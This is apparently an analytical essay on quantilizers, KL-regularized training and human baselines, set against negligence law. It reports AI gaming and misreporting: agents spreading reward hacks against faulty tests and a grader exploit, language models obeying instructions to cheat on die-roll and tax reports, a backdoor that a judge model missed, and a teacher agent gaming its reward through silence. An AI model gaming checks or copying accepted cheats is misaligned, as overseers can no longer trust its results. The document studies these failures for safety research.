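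The law forgives some mistakes. Grady contrasts two cases. In one, a court found clear negligence when an amusement park employee once failed to brake a roller coaster before a curve. In the other, a Colorado jury excused a lawyer who forgot to file a claim in time, and an appeals court upheld the verdict because lawyers don't have to be infallible. Courts also make allowances for people who make mistakes in an emergency that someone else created. Gregson (2025), in *Errors of Judgment and the Reasonable Person*, argues that judges who excuse a mere "error of judgment" are recognizing that the reasonable person is human and sometimes gets things wrong. None of these allowances would excuse someone who deliberately disabled an emergency stop to save a few minutes.

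### Careful acts that nobody has tried

Suppose an AI system could find failing parts by comparing the sounds of thousands of machines. This costs $5 per machine and is more reliable than the $500 check. No worker has ever done it, so its base probability is zero. A quantilizer will therefore never choose it, and the quantilizer's guarantee depends on excluding such actions.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the same problem on a larger scale. A model that acts as a good person would is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because people hardly ever do either. If designers ask the model to act like an unusually capable person, both outcomes become more likely.

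Negligence law permits the new method if it is used carefully, since novelty isn't a factor in the Hand formula. If the method became widely available, a company might even be negligent for not using it, as the tug owner was for not having radios.

Still, innovators take a legal risk. Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argued in *Torts and Innovation* (2008) that courts' reliance on custom taxes innovators and subsidizes those who copy conventional technology. A review on Jotwell applies this to doctors. A doctor who tries a new procedure departs from custom, so her conduct may look unreasonable if the patient is harmed. By contrast, *Torts v. Technology* (2016) argues that American tort law accommodates new technology and spares firms potentially ruinous liability for risks that nobody could have known about.

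Parchomovsky and Stein's argument is strongest for medicine, where custom alone long set the standard. In most other fields, custom is only evidence, and a company with good test results can reasonably defend an unusual method. Even a doctor can try an unusual procedure and defend it later, whereas a quantilizer can't try it.

### Harm that nobody has noticed

Protecting innovators means that people hurt by an unknowable risk usually can't recover damages under negligence law. *Origin of the Modern Standard of Due Care in Negligence* defines negligence as behavior that a reasonable person would recognize as creating a risk that outweighs the usefulness of the act, so an act isn't negligent if no reasonable person would recognize its risk.

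The exact accident doesn't have to be predictable for someone to be liable. Rane describes *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), in which a young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat soaked in gasoline ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The company was liable because an explosion was a foreseeable result of using gasoline there, even though nobody could have foreseen that a rat would set it off.

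Rane suggests treating AI in the same way. If developers know that a type of model behaves erratically, erratic behavior is a foreseeable risk, whatever form it takes. This prevents developers from using a model's unpredictability as an excuse, but "erratic behavior" is so broad that it could cover almost any accident. To tell careful developers from careless ones, courts would have to ask about more specific dangers, which are harder to foresee. Rane (2026) says in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people can't instinctively predict harmful AI behavior, and that those who could learn to predict it currently have the least incentive to do so.

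Negligence law can also exclude harm that everyone recognizes. In an example from Fennell, a ball leaves a cricket club's unfenced ground at seven feet ten inches and hits a pedestrian. A six-foot fence would have been worth building. Raising it to eight feet would have cost another $200 and prevented only $100 of expected harm. The club was negligent not to build the six-foot fence, but that fence wouldn't have stopped the ball, so on a simple analysis the club isn't liable. Fennell then questions this result. A quantilizer's bound would include the pedestrian's injury whether or not a worthwhile precaution could have prevented it.

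Suppose maintenance workers use a certain solvent in 1% of jobs, and each use causes $20,000 of damage years later that nobody traces to the solvent. A court wouldn't find the workers negligent, because a reasonable person wouldn't have known. But a 0.1-quantilizer can use the solvent in at most 10% of jobs, which limits the expected damage to $2,000 per job, compared with $200 for the workers. This limit works even if nobody discovers that the solvent is harmful. The same limit applies to much larger dangers. MIRI's announcement suggests that a superintelligent system might have an incentive to seize control of resources, and that a quantilizer would be less likely to do so if its base distribution made such plans improbable.

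This protection depends on the harmful act being rare, while a court can find negligence in something that everyone does. If all 1,000 maintenance decisions had been to skip the $500 check, the base distribution would contain no checks, and a quantilizer could never choose one, whatever its proxy utility or value of q. A court could still find every skip negligent if someone showed that the check was worth its cost, much as the court in *Helling v. Carey* rejected the eye specialists' custom.

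## Do human baselines carry human wrongdoing into AI conduct?

A baseline built from human conduct includes human wrongdoing. An AI can inherit this wrongdoing by imitating people, in which case it lies and cuts corners as often as they do. Selection can also introduce wrongdoing. A quantilizer selects at random from the highest-scoring actions in the baseline, so if wrongdoing scores well, it will do wrong more often than people do. The quantilizer's guarantee permits this because it limits only the size of the increase.

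### How a 2% habit becomes a 20% habit

Let w be the share of wrongful acts in the base distribution, which is the sum of D(a) over all the wrongful acts. An imitator does wrong with probability w. A q-quantilizer makes no act more than 1/q times as likely as it is among people, so the wrongful acts together have a probability of at most w/q. Since no probability can exceed 1, the quantilizer's share of wrongful acts is at most

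min(1, w/q).

It reaches this limit when wrongful acts score higher than all others, because they then fill the top slice first. Suppose brokers misstate a fund's fees in 2% of their sales pitches, and these pitches earn the most commission. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10% of pitches. The misstatements make up a fifth of that slice, so the system misstates the fees 20% of the time. If brokers misstate the fees in 10% of pitches, the misstatements fill the slice and the system misstates the fees every time. The table gives the highest possible share of wrongful acts for several values of w and q.

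| Share among people (w) | Imitation (q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The bound on hidden cost holds in every cell, so designers who checked only the bound would find no problem. If each misstatement costs a client $500, brokers who misstate the fees in 2% of pitches cause an expected loss of $10 per pitch. The 0.1-quantilizer causes an expected loss of $100, ten times as much, which is the most the bound allows. When brokers misstate the fees in 10% of pitches, the losses are $50 and $500.

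How close a system comes to the limit depends on the proxy utility. If s is the fraction of wrongful acts that score well enough to enter the slice, the system's share of wrongful acts is w × s/q. When half of the misstatements score in the top tenth, their share rises from 2% to 10%. When wrongdoing is unrelated to the score, only a tenth of the misstatements enter the slice and the share stays at 2%. Selection can also remove wrongdoing that scores badly. A driving system whose proxy rewards smooth trips would seldom copy motorists who brake late because they are texting.

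Current training methods often push models toward harmful conduct. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models exploit flaws in how their work is scored. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised this rate by 32% to 170%. These models weren't quantilizers and had no fixed limit on the increase. But even a mild quantilizer, with a q of 0.37, could in the worst case multiply the rate by 2.7, which is the same as a 170% increase.

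### How often do people cheat?

Much of the experimental evidence on w concerns lying for small amounts of money. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies and found that people lie surprisingly little, although economists had assumed for decades that people misreport private information whenever it pays. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 565 experiments with 44,050 choices and estimated how many people lied in each of four common designs.

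| Design | What participants do | Average share who lie |
|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | Tell another participant, truthfully or not, which option pays that person more | 51% |
| Die roll | Roll a die in private and report the number, with higher numbers paying more | 52% at most |
| Matrix task | Search for pairs of numbers that add up to 10, then report how many they found | 48% |
| Coin flip | Toss a coin in private and report whether they won | About 30% |

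In a typical die-roll experiment, only the participant sees the die, so researchers have to infer how many people lied. About 17% of people should roll a 1. If only 8% report one, then about 53% of those who rolled a 1 must have reported something else. This figure is an upper limit for the whole group because people who roll a 1 have the most to gain by lying.

The two reviews are easier to reconcile when we consider the size of the lies, because many people lie but most of them stop well short of the largest lie. If a die pays $1 per point, honest reports average $3.50 and a group that always claimed a 6 would average $6. Gerlach and colleagues found an average claim equivalent to $4.24, so participants took only about 30% of the extra money available. In the matrix task, participants claimed to have solved just 17% of the problems they hadn't solved.

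A quantilizer that ranks reports by payout lies less moderately than people do. Suppose that 40% of people who roll a 1 lie, and a quarter of those liars claim a 6. Claims of 6 then make up 10% of reports, which is the entire top tenth that a 0.1-quantilizer samples from. After rolling a 1, it therefore always claims a 6, although 90% of people report something lower. Raising q reduces the lying only gradually. If 30% of people lie after losing a coin toss, a 0.5-quantilizer lies after 60% of its losing tosses.

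These rates are not reliable estimates of w for a particular job. They varied widely between experiments, and Gerlach and colleagues found signs that selective publication had distorted them. About 77% of the experiments used university or college students, and people lied more in laboratories than in field studies. Lying to an experimenter about a coin has no obvious victim, whereas a broker who misstates fees takes money from a client. But when q is 0.1, even a w well below 50% can cause trouble.

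### Deleting the wrongful acts

Designers who want to delete wrongful acts from the record before they build the base distribution can't always identify them. In the coin-flip experiments, if 66% of participants report winning a fair toss, researchers know that many of them lied but can't tell which ones. Workplace records have similar gaps, since an inspector's tick on a form doesn't show whether the inspector looked at the machine.

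Even after a filter removes most wrongful acts from the record, an AI may do wrong as often as the people in it did. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recorded acts are wrongful, and a filter removes 90 of them and nothing else. Of the remaining 910 acts, 10 are wrongful, or 1.1%. If those 10 all rank in the top tenth by score, a 0.1-quantilizer does wrong 11% of the time, slightly more than the 10% in the original record. To keep its rate down to 1%, the filter would have to catch more than 99% of the wrongful acts. The acts it misses may also be the most profitable, since a broker who hides a misstatement well probably keeps more of the proceeds.

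Filtering also weakens the protection against harms that nobody has noticed. Deleting a fraction f of the record makes every remaining act 1/(1 − f) times as likely, which is a minor change if f is 9%. But the maintenance workers skipped 950 of 1,000 checks, so deleting the skips leaves only 50 acts. If one of those 50 involved a solvent that does undiscovered damage, the solvent's share rises from 0.1% to 2%. A 0.1-quantilizer could then use it 20% of the time, which is 200 times the workers' original rate. Filtering therefore weakens the protection only slightly when a wrong is rare but severely when it is common, and quantilization does least to restrain common wrongs.

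Another option is to filter what the system produces. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) examines what such filters can achieve. Many training methods preserve a model's support, the set of outputs with a probability above zero, so they make harmful outputs less likely but none of them impossible. A filter that can check only a few outputs then has to deal with the harmful ones that remain possible.

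Suppose 10% of a model's answers to some prompt are harmful, and a perfect filter chooses the safest of four independent answers. All four will be harmful once in 10,000 times, leaving the filter nothing safe to choose. Dutt and colleagues tested several kinds of filter on a range of language models. Harmful outputs became rarer as the filters took more samples, but the rate leveled off above zero. They identified harm largely by keywords, so some of the remaining outputs could have been mislabeled as harmful. A filter could also return no answer when all four are harmful, but it would then refuse some requests that the model could have handled safely.

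Deleting an act from the base distribution rules it out for a quantilizer, but only if the designers recognize every version of it. A filter for false statements about fees might miss a broker who gives the correct figure so quickly that the client doesn't hear it.

### Choosing better people to copy

Designers could instead start with people who rarely do wrong, or record people in conditions that make wrongdoing less tempting. Gerlach and colleagues found less lying in experiments where researchers could trace a participant's true result. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported ten die rolls for 1 to 6 cents each, and 95% reported every roll honestly. The researchers could check the reports against the rolls, and the stakes were tiny, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier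 experiments.

Selection can amplify even a low rate of lying. If 5% of reports after a low roll were lies, a 0.1-quantilizer could lie half the time. Someone who lies 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 demonstrations without a lie, so designers with 300 honest demonstrations can't rule out a rate of 1%. If the system draws on a model of that person, instead of replaying the 300 recorded acts, it could lie 10% of the time. The demonstrations must also include temptations, because an honest report of a 6 doesn't show what the same person would have done after rolling a 1.

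Somebody also has to choose the demonstrators, and that person may profit from a bad choice. Köbis and colleagues tested a close version of this. They assigned 597 people either to report die rolls themselves or to have a machine report them. The person kept the money either way. Among those using a machine, one group wrote a rule for what it should report after each roll. Another group trained it by picking one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, partly inflated or always 6. A third group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit."

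| How people handled the die rolls | Share who chose full honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

The results were nearly the same in a second experiment with 801 people, where those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating morally easier, because people can get a dishonest result without asking for one. Choosing training examples resembles choosing a base distribution, and setting the dial resembles choosing a proxy utility. A human baseline can therefore contain the designer's dishonesty as well as the demonstrators'. Customers may add more dishonesty through the agents they choose. In a further experiment, people who could see several agents' past reports preferred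 dishonest ones, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Orders that people refuse

The same research directly compared people with models, and the people did better. Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for an agent that would report die rolls on their behalf. They gave the instructions to 975 human agents and to language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a similar task, the agents declared someone's earnings, which were taxed at 35%, with the tax going to the Red Cross.

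Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the die-roll instructions meant for the other, so the wording didn't explain it. Adding a line after the participant's instructions that explicitly forbade misreporting die rolls reduced the models' cheating more than a general reminder about fairness did.

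Imitating these human agents would have made the models more honest, since most people refused to cheat fully. Imitation can therefore pass on human scruples as well as human faults. Selection could still undo the benefit if designers scored each response by how fully it carried out the instructions. A 0.1-quantilizer, which samples from the top-scoring 10% of human responses, would then obey every time, because 25% of people obeyed. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones differ widely in how they respond to a chance to cheat.

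### When the examples come from other agents

So far w has been a fixed share of a fixed record, but in a working group it can change within minutes because each member sees what the others get away with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code that merely satisfied the faulty test, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task honestly.

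When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared file that contained each teammate's code from the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Copying explained only part of the cheating. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence that told agents the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and weren't given the sentence.

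Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission. One agent wrote in its reasoning that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable," which resembles the tug owner's defense that Hand rejected. When agents also read in the file that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. Rejection may have offered only partial protection because the file still gave agents a working method. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat cheated too.

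Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Over the next three rounds, cheating rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents gave warnings, the cheating rate after three rounds was only 12%. In a team chat, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the file had no label on the cheat, but 82% did if the file already marked it as accepted when the warning came.

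Cheating does not inevitably spread. All 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem in the networks followed the rule, although agents in another experiment often cheated again when the new problem came up in the same conversation. The effect of seeing one accepted cheat also varied greatly by model. The cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 agents and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view.

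The experiments used only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A case at Google DeepMind suggests that cheating can spread without either condition. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems and correctly solved 37 of them in about an hour. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. Some agents held back at first but adopted the exploit under competitive pressure.

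Vaid's experiments had no human participants, so they can't show whether programmers would copy a cheat as readily. Earlier research on social norms, which Vaid cites, found that people also break rules more often after seeing others do so. A record of human conduct may therefore depend on what the people in it had recently seen colleagues get away with. Designers who pool records from many workplaces will average honest teams together with corrupt ones.

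Selection becomes more dangerous if designers use a system's accepted work as the next base distribution. With a q of 0.1, wrongdoing at a rate of 2% could reach 20% in the first version and 100% in the second. With a q of 0.5, reaching 100% would take six versions. Each version stays within its guarantee, which is relative only to the version before, but after n versions the limit relative to the original people is 1/qⁿ. Designers can avoid this by using the human record as the base each time. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats that enter a training set or a shared memory cause lasting misconduct.

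### Training on verdicts

Developers can also train a model on judgments about its conduct, which replaces part of the descriptive baseline with a normative standard. *Emergent Alignment* describes one such method. A frozen copy of the model labels each answer according to a written standard, such as what a law-abiding reasonable person would do. If it labels an answer as bad, the system generates a better one, and the model trains on the pair. The quantity that training minimizes is

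L = L_task + λ × L_judgment.

L_task measures how badly the model does its assigned task. L_judgment falls as the model shifts probability from the bad answer to the better one, relative to the frozen copy. The weight λ was 0.1, so the task counted for much more than the verdicts.

The experiment trained a small model to cheat on programming tasks, because earlier research had found that such training can cause misconduct on unrelated subjects. A larger model then scored the small model's answers to 24 harmless questions for alignment. The average score was 91 with the method and 85 without it, while four other methods scored between 86 and 90. This difference is hard to interpret because the larger model sometimes gave 85 or 90 to answers that a human reader would have found blameless.

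The method also left the model about as good at cheating on code as before. That was intended, as a sign that the verdicts didn't interfere with the assigned task. But it means that in this experiment the verdicts limited the spread of misconduct to other subjects without removing the misconduct that the task rewarded, which is the kind that selection for a high score causes.

The choice of standard made almost no difference to the scores. The experiment tried the reasonable person, Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, a version with a fourth law about protecting humanity, and the question of what Jesus would do. Perhaps the questions were too easy to reveal differences between the standards, or perhaps the model applied its existing criteria for a bad answer regardless of the prompt. A better test would include cases where the right answer depends on details, such as a safety check that is worth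 doing at $500 but not at $1,500.

A frozen copy used as a judge can't correct faults it doesn't recognize. The paper argues that if the original model is ethical, each stronger model trained this way will be too, but this assumes that the judge notices every relevant wrong. It missed bad behavior that a model concealed until a trigger activated it, though it detected and corrected the behavior once it was active. A judge that learned from human writing may also approve of wrongs that most people excuse, and its verdicts would then train those wrongs into the new models.

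### Does a baseline still need no theory of right and wrong?

Designers can rely on quantilization's guarantee without saying what counts as harm. Every remedy for inherited wrongdoing gives up some of this advantage, because someone must label the wrongful acts to filter out of a record, decide which demonstrators are exemplary, or give the verdicts used to train a model.

The designers don't need a complete theory of ethics. Because the system's share of wrongful acts is w × s/q, they can concentrate on wrongful acts that score well. From a record of 1,000 equally common acts, a 0.1-quantilizer can pick only the 100 with the highest scores, so the designers can read those and ignore the rest. If they delete some, they also have to read the acts that move into the top 100. They can remove thefts and forged inspections without settling deep ethical questions, because nearly everyone agrees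 that those are wrong.

Disputed practices are harder to handle. Suppose 15% of brokers stay silent when a client would do better with a rival's cheaper fund, and that silence pays well. Some people consider this ordinary salesmanship, and others a betrayal of the client. If the designers delete it from the baseline, they side with the critics. If they leave it in, a 0.1-quantilizer may stay silent every time, which most brokers don't do. Leaving it in would be closer to neutral for an imitator, which would stay silent 15% of the time.

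Public opinion about reasonable conduct could settle some of these cases, but it doesn't set a clear boundary. In Tobia's experiments, the number of lies people considered legally reasonable was far below the average but above zero. A filter based on those answers would remove most lies but keep a few. Designers who wanted no lies at all would have to overrule the public, and they would also rule out a nurse's reassurance to a frightened patient that the needle won't hurt.

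The people who label the acts can also be wrong. Two centuries ago, a filter that followed respectable opinion might have deleted every record of a woman practicing law. Quantilization would have made that mistake hard to reverse, because a high score cannot restore a deleted act. The mistake would also have been hard to notice. A client who loses money to a lying broker may complain, but few people complain about a good act that a system never considers.

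## Can a learned model of people serve as the baseline?

Nobody has the true distribution of human actions. Designers have records of what some people did, usually once in each situation, and those situations won't recur exactly. To cover new ones, they can train a model to predict what a person would do and have the quantilizer sample from its predictions. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats sampling from such a model as the natural way to build a quantilizer, and a language model trained on human writing is an obvious candidate for the predictive model.

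The guarantee then limits the system relative to the model instead of relative to people. If the model gives an action a probability of M(a), a q-quantilizer picks it with probability at most M(a)/q. Suppose the model predicts a risky trade 5 times as often as traders actually make it. A 0.1-quantilizer can then make that trade up to 50 times as often as traders do. If traders never make the trade but the model gives it a probability of 0.5%, the system can make it up to 5% of the time.

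### When the predictor is too good

Better models don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a model accurately predicts, with 99.9% certainty, that a particular trader will split a large order into ten parts. All her other actions share the remaining 0.1%, which is at most 1% of the slice that a 0.1-quantilizer samples from. The system will therefore split the order at least 99% of the time, whatever the proxy utility is. Lowering q to 0.001 would let it choose other actions, but only ones she would almost never take.

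A worse predictor gives the quantilizer more actions to choose from, but the extra ones come from the predictor's errors. If the model is only 80% sure what the trader will do, the other 20% may include actions the trader would never consider, and selecting for profit may favor exactly those.

One reply is that people leave many things undone because they didn't think of them, not because they judged them to be bad. Designers could therefore vary incidental details, such as the order in which the trader sees her options or a word she has just read, and combine the model's predictions across the variations. This should usually be harmless, but sometimes the detail matters. For example, predictions for a slightly warmer room are a poor guide to whether someone should wear a jacket in this one.

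Designers could also pool predictions for many traders, since traders differ from one another even if each is predictable. The designers would have to hold the client's circumstances fixed. Otherwise the model might suggest selling everything because other clients needed cash, even though this client doesn't.

### What a careful imitator can't rule out

Prediction errors matter most in situations that the record doesn't cover. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies these errors in a common method of training language models. Developers start with a base model that predicts human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) still describes this trade-off between raising the reward and staying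 close to the base model as the core of the usual alignment methods.

The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If P is the new system and M is the base model, then

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(a) × log(P(a)/M(a)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A system identical to the base model has a divergence of 0. A 0.1-quantilizer makes each action in its slice 10 times as likely, so its divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

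A system can stay close to a learned model of people and still act in ways those people never would. Suppose traders never disable a certain risk alarm, but a model of them assigns a 1% probability to disabling it. The divergence from the traders to the model, KL(traders‖model), is only 0.01 nats, so the model is nearly perfect by the measure its training minimizes. An agent that copies the model has zero divergence from it, yet disables the alarm once in 100 decisions. The agent's divergence from the traders, KL(agent‖traders), is infinite because it does something they never do.

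It is reasonable for the model to give unfamiliar actions some probability. Suppose it has seen 10,000 trading days but never a negative price. One hypothesis is that the trader will carry on as usual when a negative price appears. Another is that she will carry on as usual until then and afterward follow whatever plan brings the most reward. Both predict the same behavior on every day so far, so the only reason to favor the first is that it is simpler.

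Cohen and colleagues measure simplicity by the length of a computer program. In their formal imitator, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial weight. If a hypothesis that includes a switch to maximizing reward takes 10 more bits than the same hypothesis without it, it starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. A reward-maximizing agent can act as if the hypothesis with the switch were true. It incurs a KL penalty for the switch but little afterward, because that hypothesis predicts the rest of its behavior.

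Theorem 1 makes this general. Let E be an event that has never happened before, U the utility function that the agent maximizes, and ξ the imitator. When E happens, then for any value v below the best the agent could achieve, some policy π achieves more than v while satisfying

KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / log 2.

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and d is a small constant. The term vξ is the target v times the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. Very short programs can add up rewards or recognize a simple event like a negative price. The limit covers the agent's whole future up to a chosen horizon. If the limit is any looser than this, the agent can wait for a simple, unexpected event and then pursue near-maximal reward, even if the people in the record would never have done so.

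More data helps very little. The amount of data doesn't appear in the formula, and a longer record only makes the simplest event yet to happen more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare the problem with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after their developers have collected enormous amounts of data.

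The theorem's imitator is Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the limit, but it doesn't show that training will find one. Such a policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires something harmful. In the July 2025 conference version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues still described the AI systems of the time as too weak to show this exact failure.

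### A teacher that stops talking

They did find a mild version of the failure in an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the scores as reward. Mixtral was also the base model, imitating a human teacher. The agent had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

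With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to do the same, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more replies, and therefore more reward, into the same length. A budget of 10 nats was too small for all of these changes, but the teacher still moved toward silence. In both cases it used much of its budget on the first few replies. Once a conversation contains several empty lines, a language model predicts more of them, so continuing the pattern uses almost none of the budget.

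Cohen and colleagues asked another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which teacher was better in pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Base model against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% to 11.3% |
| Base model against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% to 15.3% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% to 17.7% |

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to selecting something that the base model does about once in 22,000 conversations. Real teachers surely respond to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence less often than that, so the agent was probably further from human conduct than a 10-nat budget would imply. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent for the 10-nat agent and more frequent for the 20-nat agent. Developers who monitor divergence per word could therefore miss a large change in behavior.

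The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent steered an imitator into silence, a simple pattern that people rarely follow, but silence would be simple even if it didn't maximize reward. The budgets were also loose by the standards of quantilization. A quantilizer that used 20 nats would have a q of about 1 in 485 million, so the result is little evidence of what would happen when q is 0.1.

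### Limiting the average or the maximum

A KL limit caps the average logarithm of P(a)/M(a) over the system's actions, while a quantilizer caps P(a)/M(a) for every action. The average can stay low even when one ratio is enormous, as long as the system rarely takes that action.

A 0.1-quantilizer makes a one-in-a-million panic trade at most once in 100,000 decisions. A KL limit of 2.3 nats, the divergence of that quantilizer, would let a system make the trade about 20% of the time. Even a limit of 0.1 nats would allow it once in 100 decisions, 10,000 times the original rate.

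Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this weakness matters. They treat the proxy utility as an action's true value plus an error, and the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, extreme errors are so rare that favoring them requires a large KL divergence. In a heavy-tailed distribution they are more common, and a system can use them to get an arbitrarily high proxy score while keeping the divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

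For example, suppose an error exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion draws. A system that raises their frequency to 1 in 1,000 adds about 1.5 points to its average score and diverges from the base model by about 0.013 nats. It can gain the same 1.5 points by raising the frequency of errors above 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, with a divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. The system can therefore get the same gain with less divergence by exploiting more extreme errors, while its average true value stays close to the base model's.

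A quantilizer can't do this, because a 0.1-quantilizer can make the errors above 1,000 at most 10 times as frequent. But the cap is better at preventing harm than at producing benefits. Kwa and colleagues also analyzed picking at random among actions that score above a threshold, which is close to quantilizing. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, the average true value of the chosen actions falls back to the base average as the threshold rises, because nearly every very high score comes from a large positive error. Strict selection is then no better than imitation. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, stricter selection keeps yielding better actions as long as they exist.

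Independence between a proxy's error and an answer's true value is a strong assumption. If a proxy makes its large errors only on mediocre answers, those answers will get the extreme scores even when the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think such a dependence may explain why models in practice get worse under heavy optimization, since the reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They scored tens of thousands of random or generated texts and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best of those texts 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats for a gain of about 0.02 points.

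That finding is reassuring for chatbots but less so for the stock-market system, because financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. The designers could prevent this failure by capping the profit that counts toward the score, but Kwa and colleagues point out that the system would then have no incentive to account for the size of a huge gain or loss.

Developers can cap how much a system raises any answer's probability without building an exact quantilizer. If the system draws 10 answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score, no answer can become more than 10 times as likely as it was under the model, because an answer must be among the 10 to be returned. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that this method, known as best-of-N, came close to the highest reward that theory allows for a given KL divergence in a safety task and a summarization task, while two common reinforcement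 learning algorithms fell well short. The cap may therefore sacrifice little reward, though it requires more computation.

A cap also weakens the failure that Theorem 1 describes. If an imitator gives a weight of about 1/1,024 to the hypothesis that the trader will start maximizing reward, a 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans will follow such a plan at most about 1% of the time. A KL limit of 2.3 nats would allow about 43%. Still, 1% is a high rate for a plan that no trader would follow. The cap scales with the model's estimate, which is never zero in an open-minded model.

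### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the system asks a person what to do instead of acting on its own.

Suppose two hypotheses about a trader remain plausible. On an ordinary day, one predicts a 70% chance that she will hold and a 30% chance that she will sell, and the other predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator holds 60% of the time, sells 30% of the time and asks for help the remaining 10%. On the first day of negative prices, one hypothesis predicts 95% and 5%, and the other predicts the reverse. The imitator then holds 5% of the time, sells 5% of the time and asks for help the remaining 90%.

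If the set is large enough, it will very probably always include the true description of the trader. The imitator's probability for any action, which is the lowest in the set, then can't exceed the trader's own, and it is zero for anything she would never do. Any KL limit relative to this imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit relative to the trader. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do." Using this imitator would also restore the quantilizer's original guarantee, since a cap of 10 times the imitator's probability would also be a cap of 10 times the trader's.

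The most obvious drawback is that the system has to ask a person for help. Cohen and others proved in earlier work that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over infinitely many steps, the total is finite. The probability therefore shrinks toward zero, but possibly slowly. If it were one over the square root of the step number, which the theorem allows, the system would ask about 2,000 times in its first million decisions. Many of these requests would come in strange situations, when a fast answer may matter most and the person may not know what to do either.

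Nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently. Developers could train several models and treat them as the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility. If the models all share a blind spot, they will agree with each other and the system won't ask for human help.

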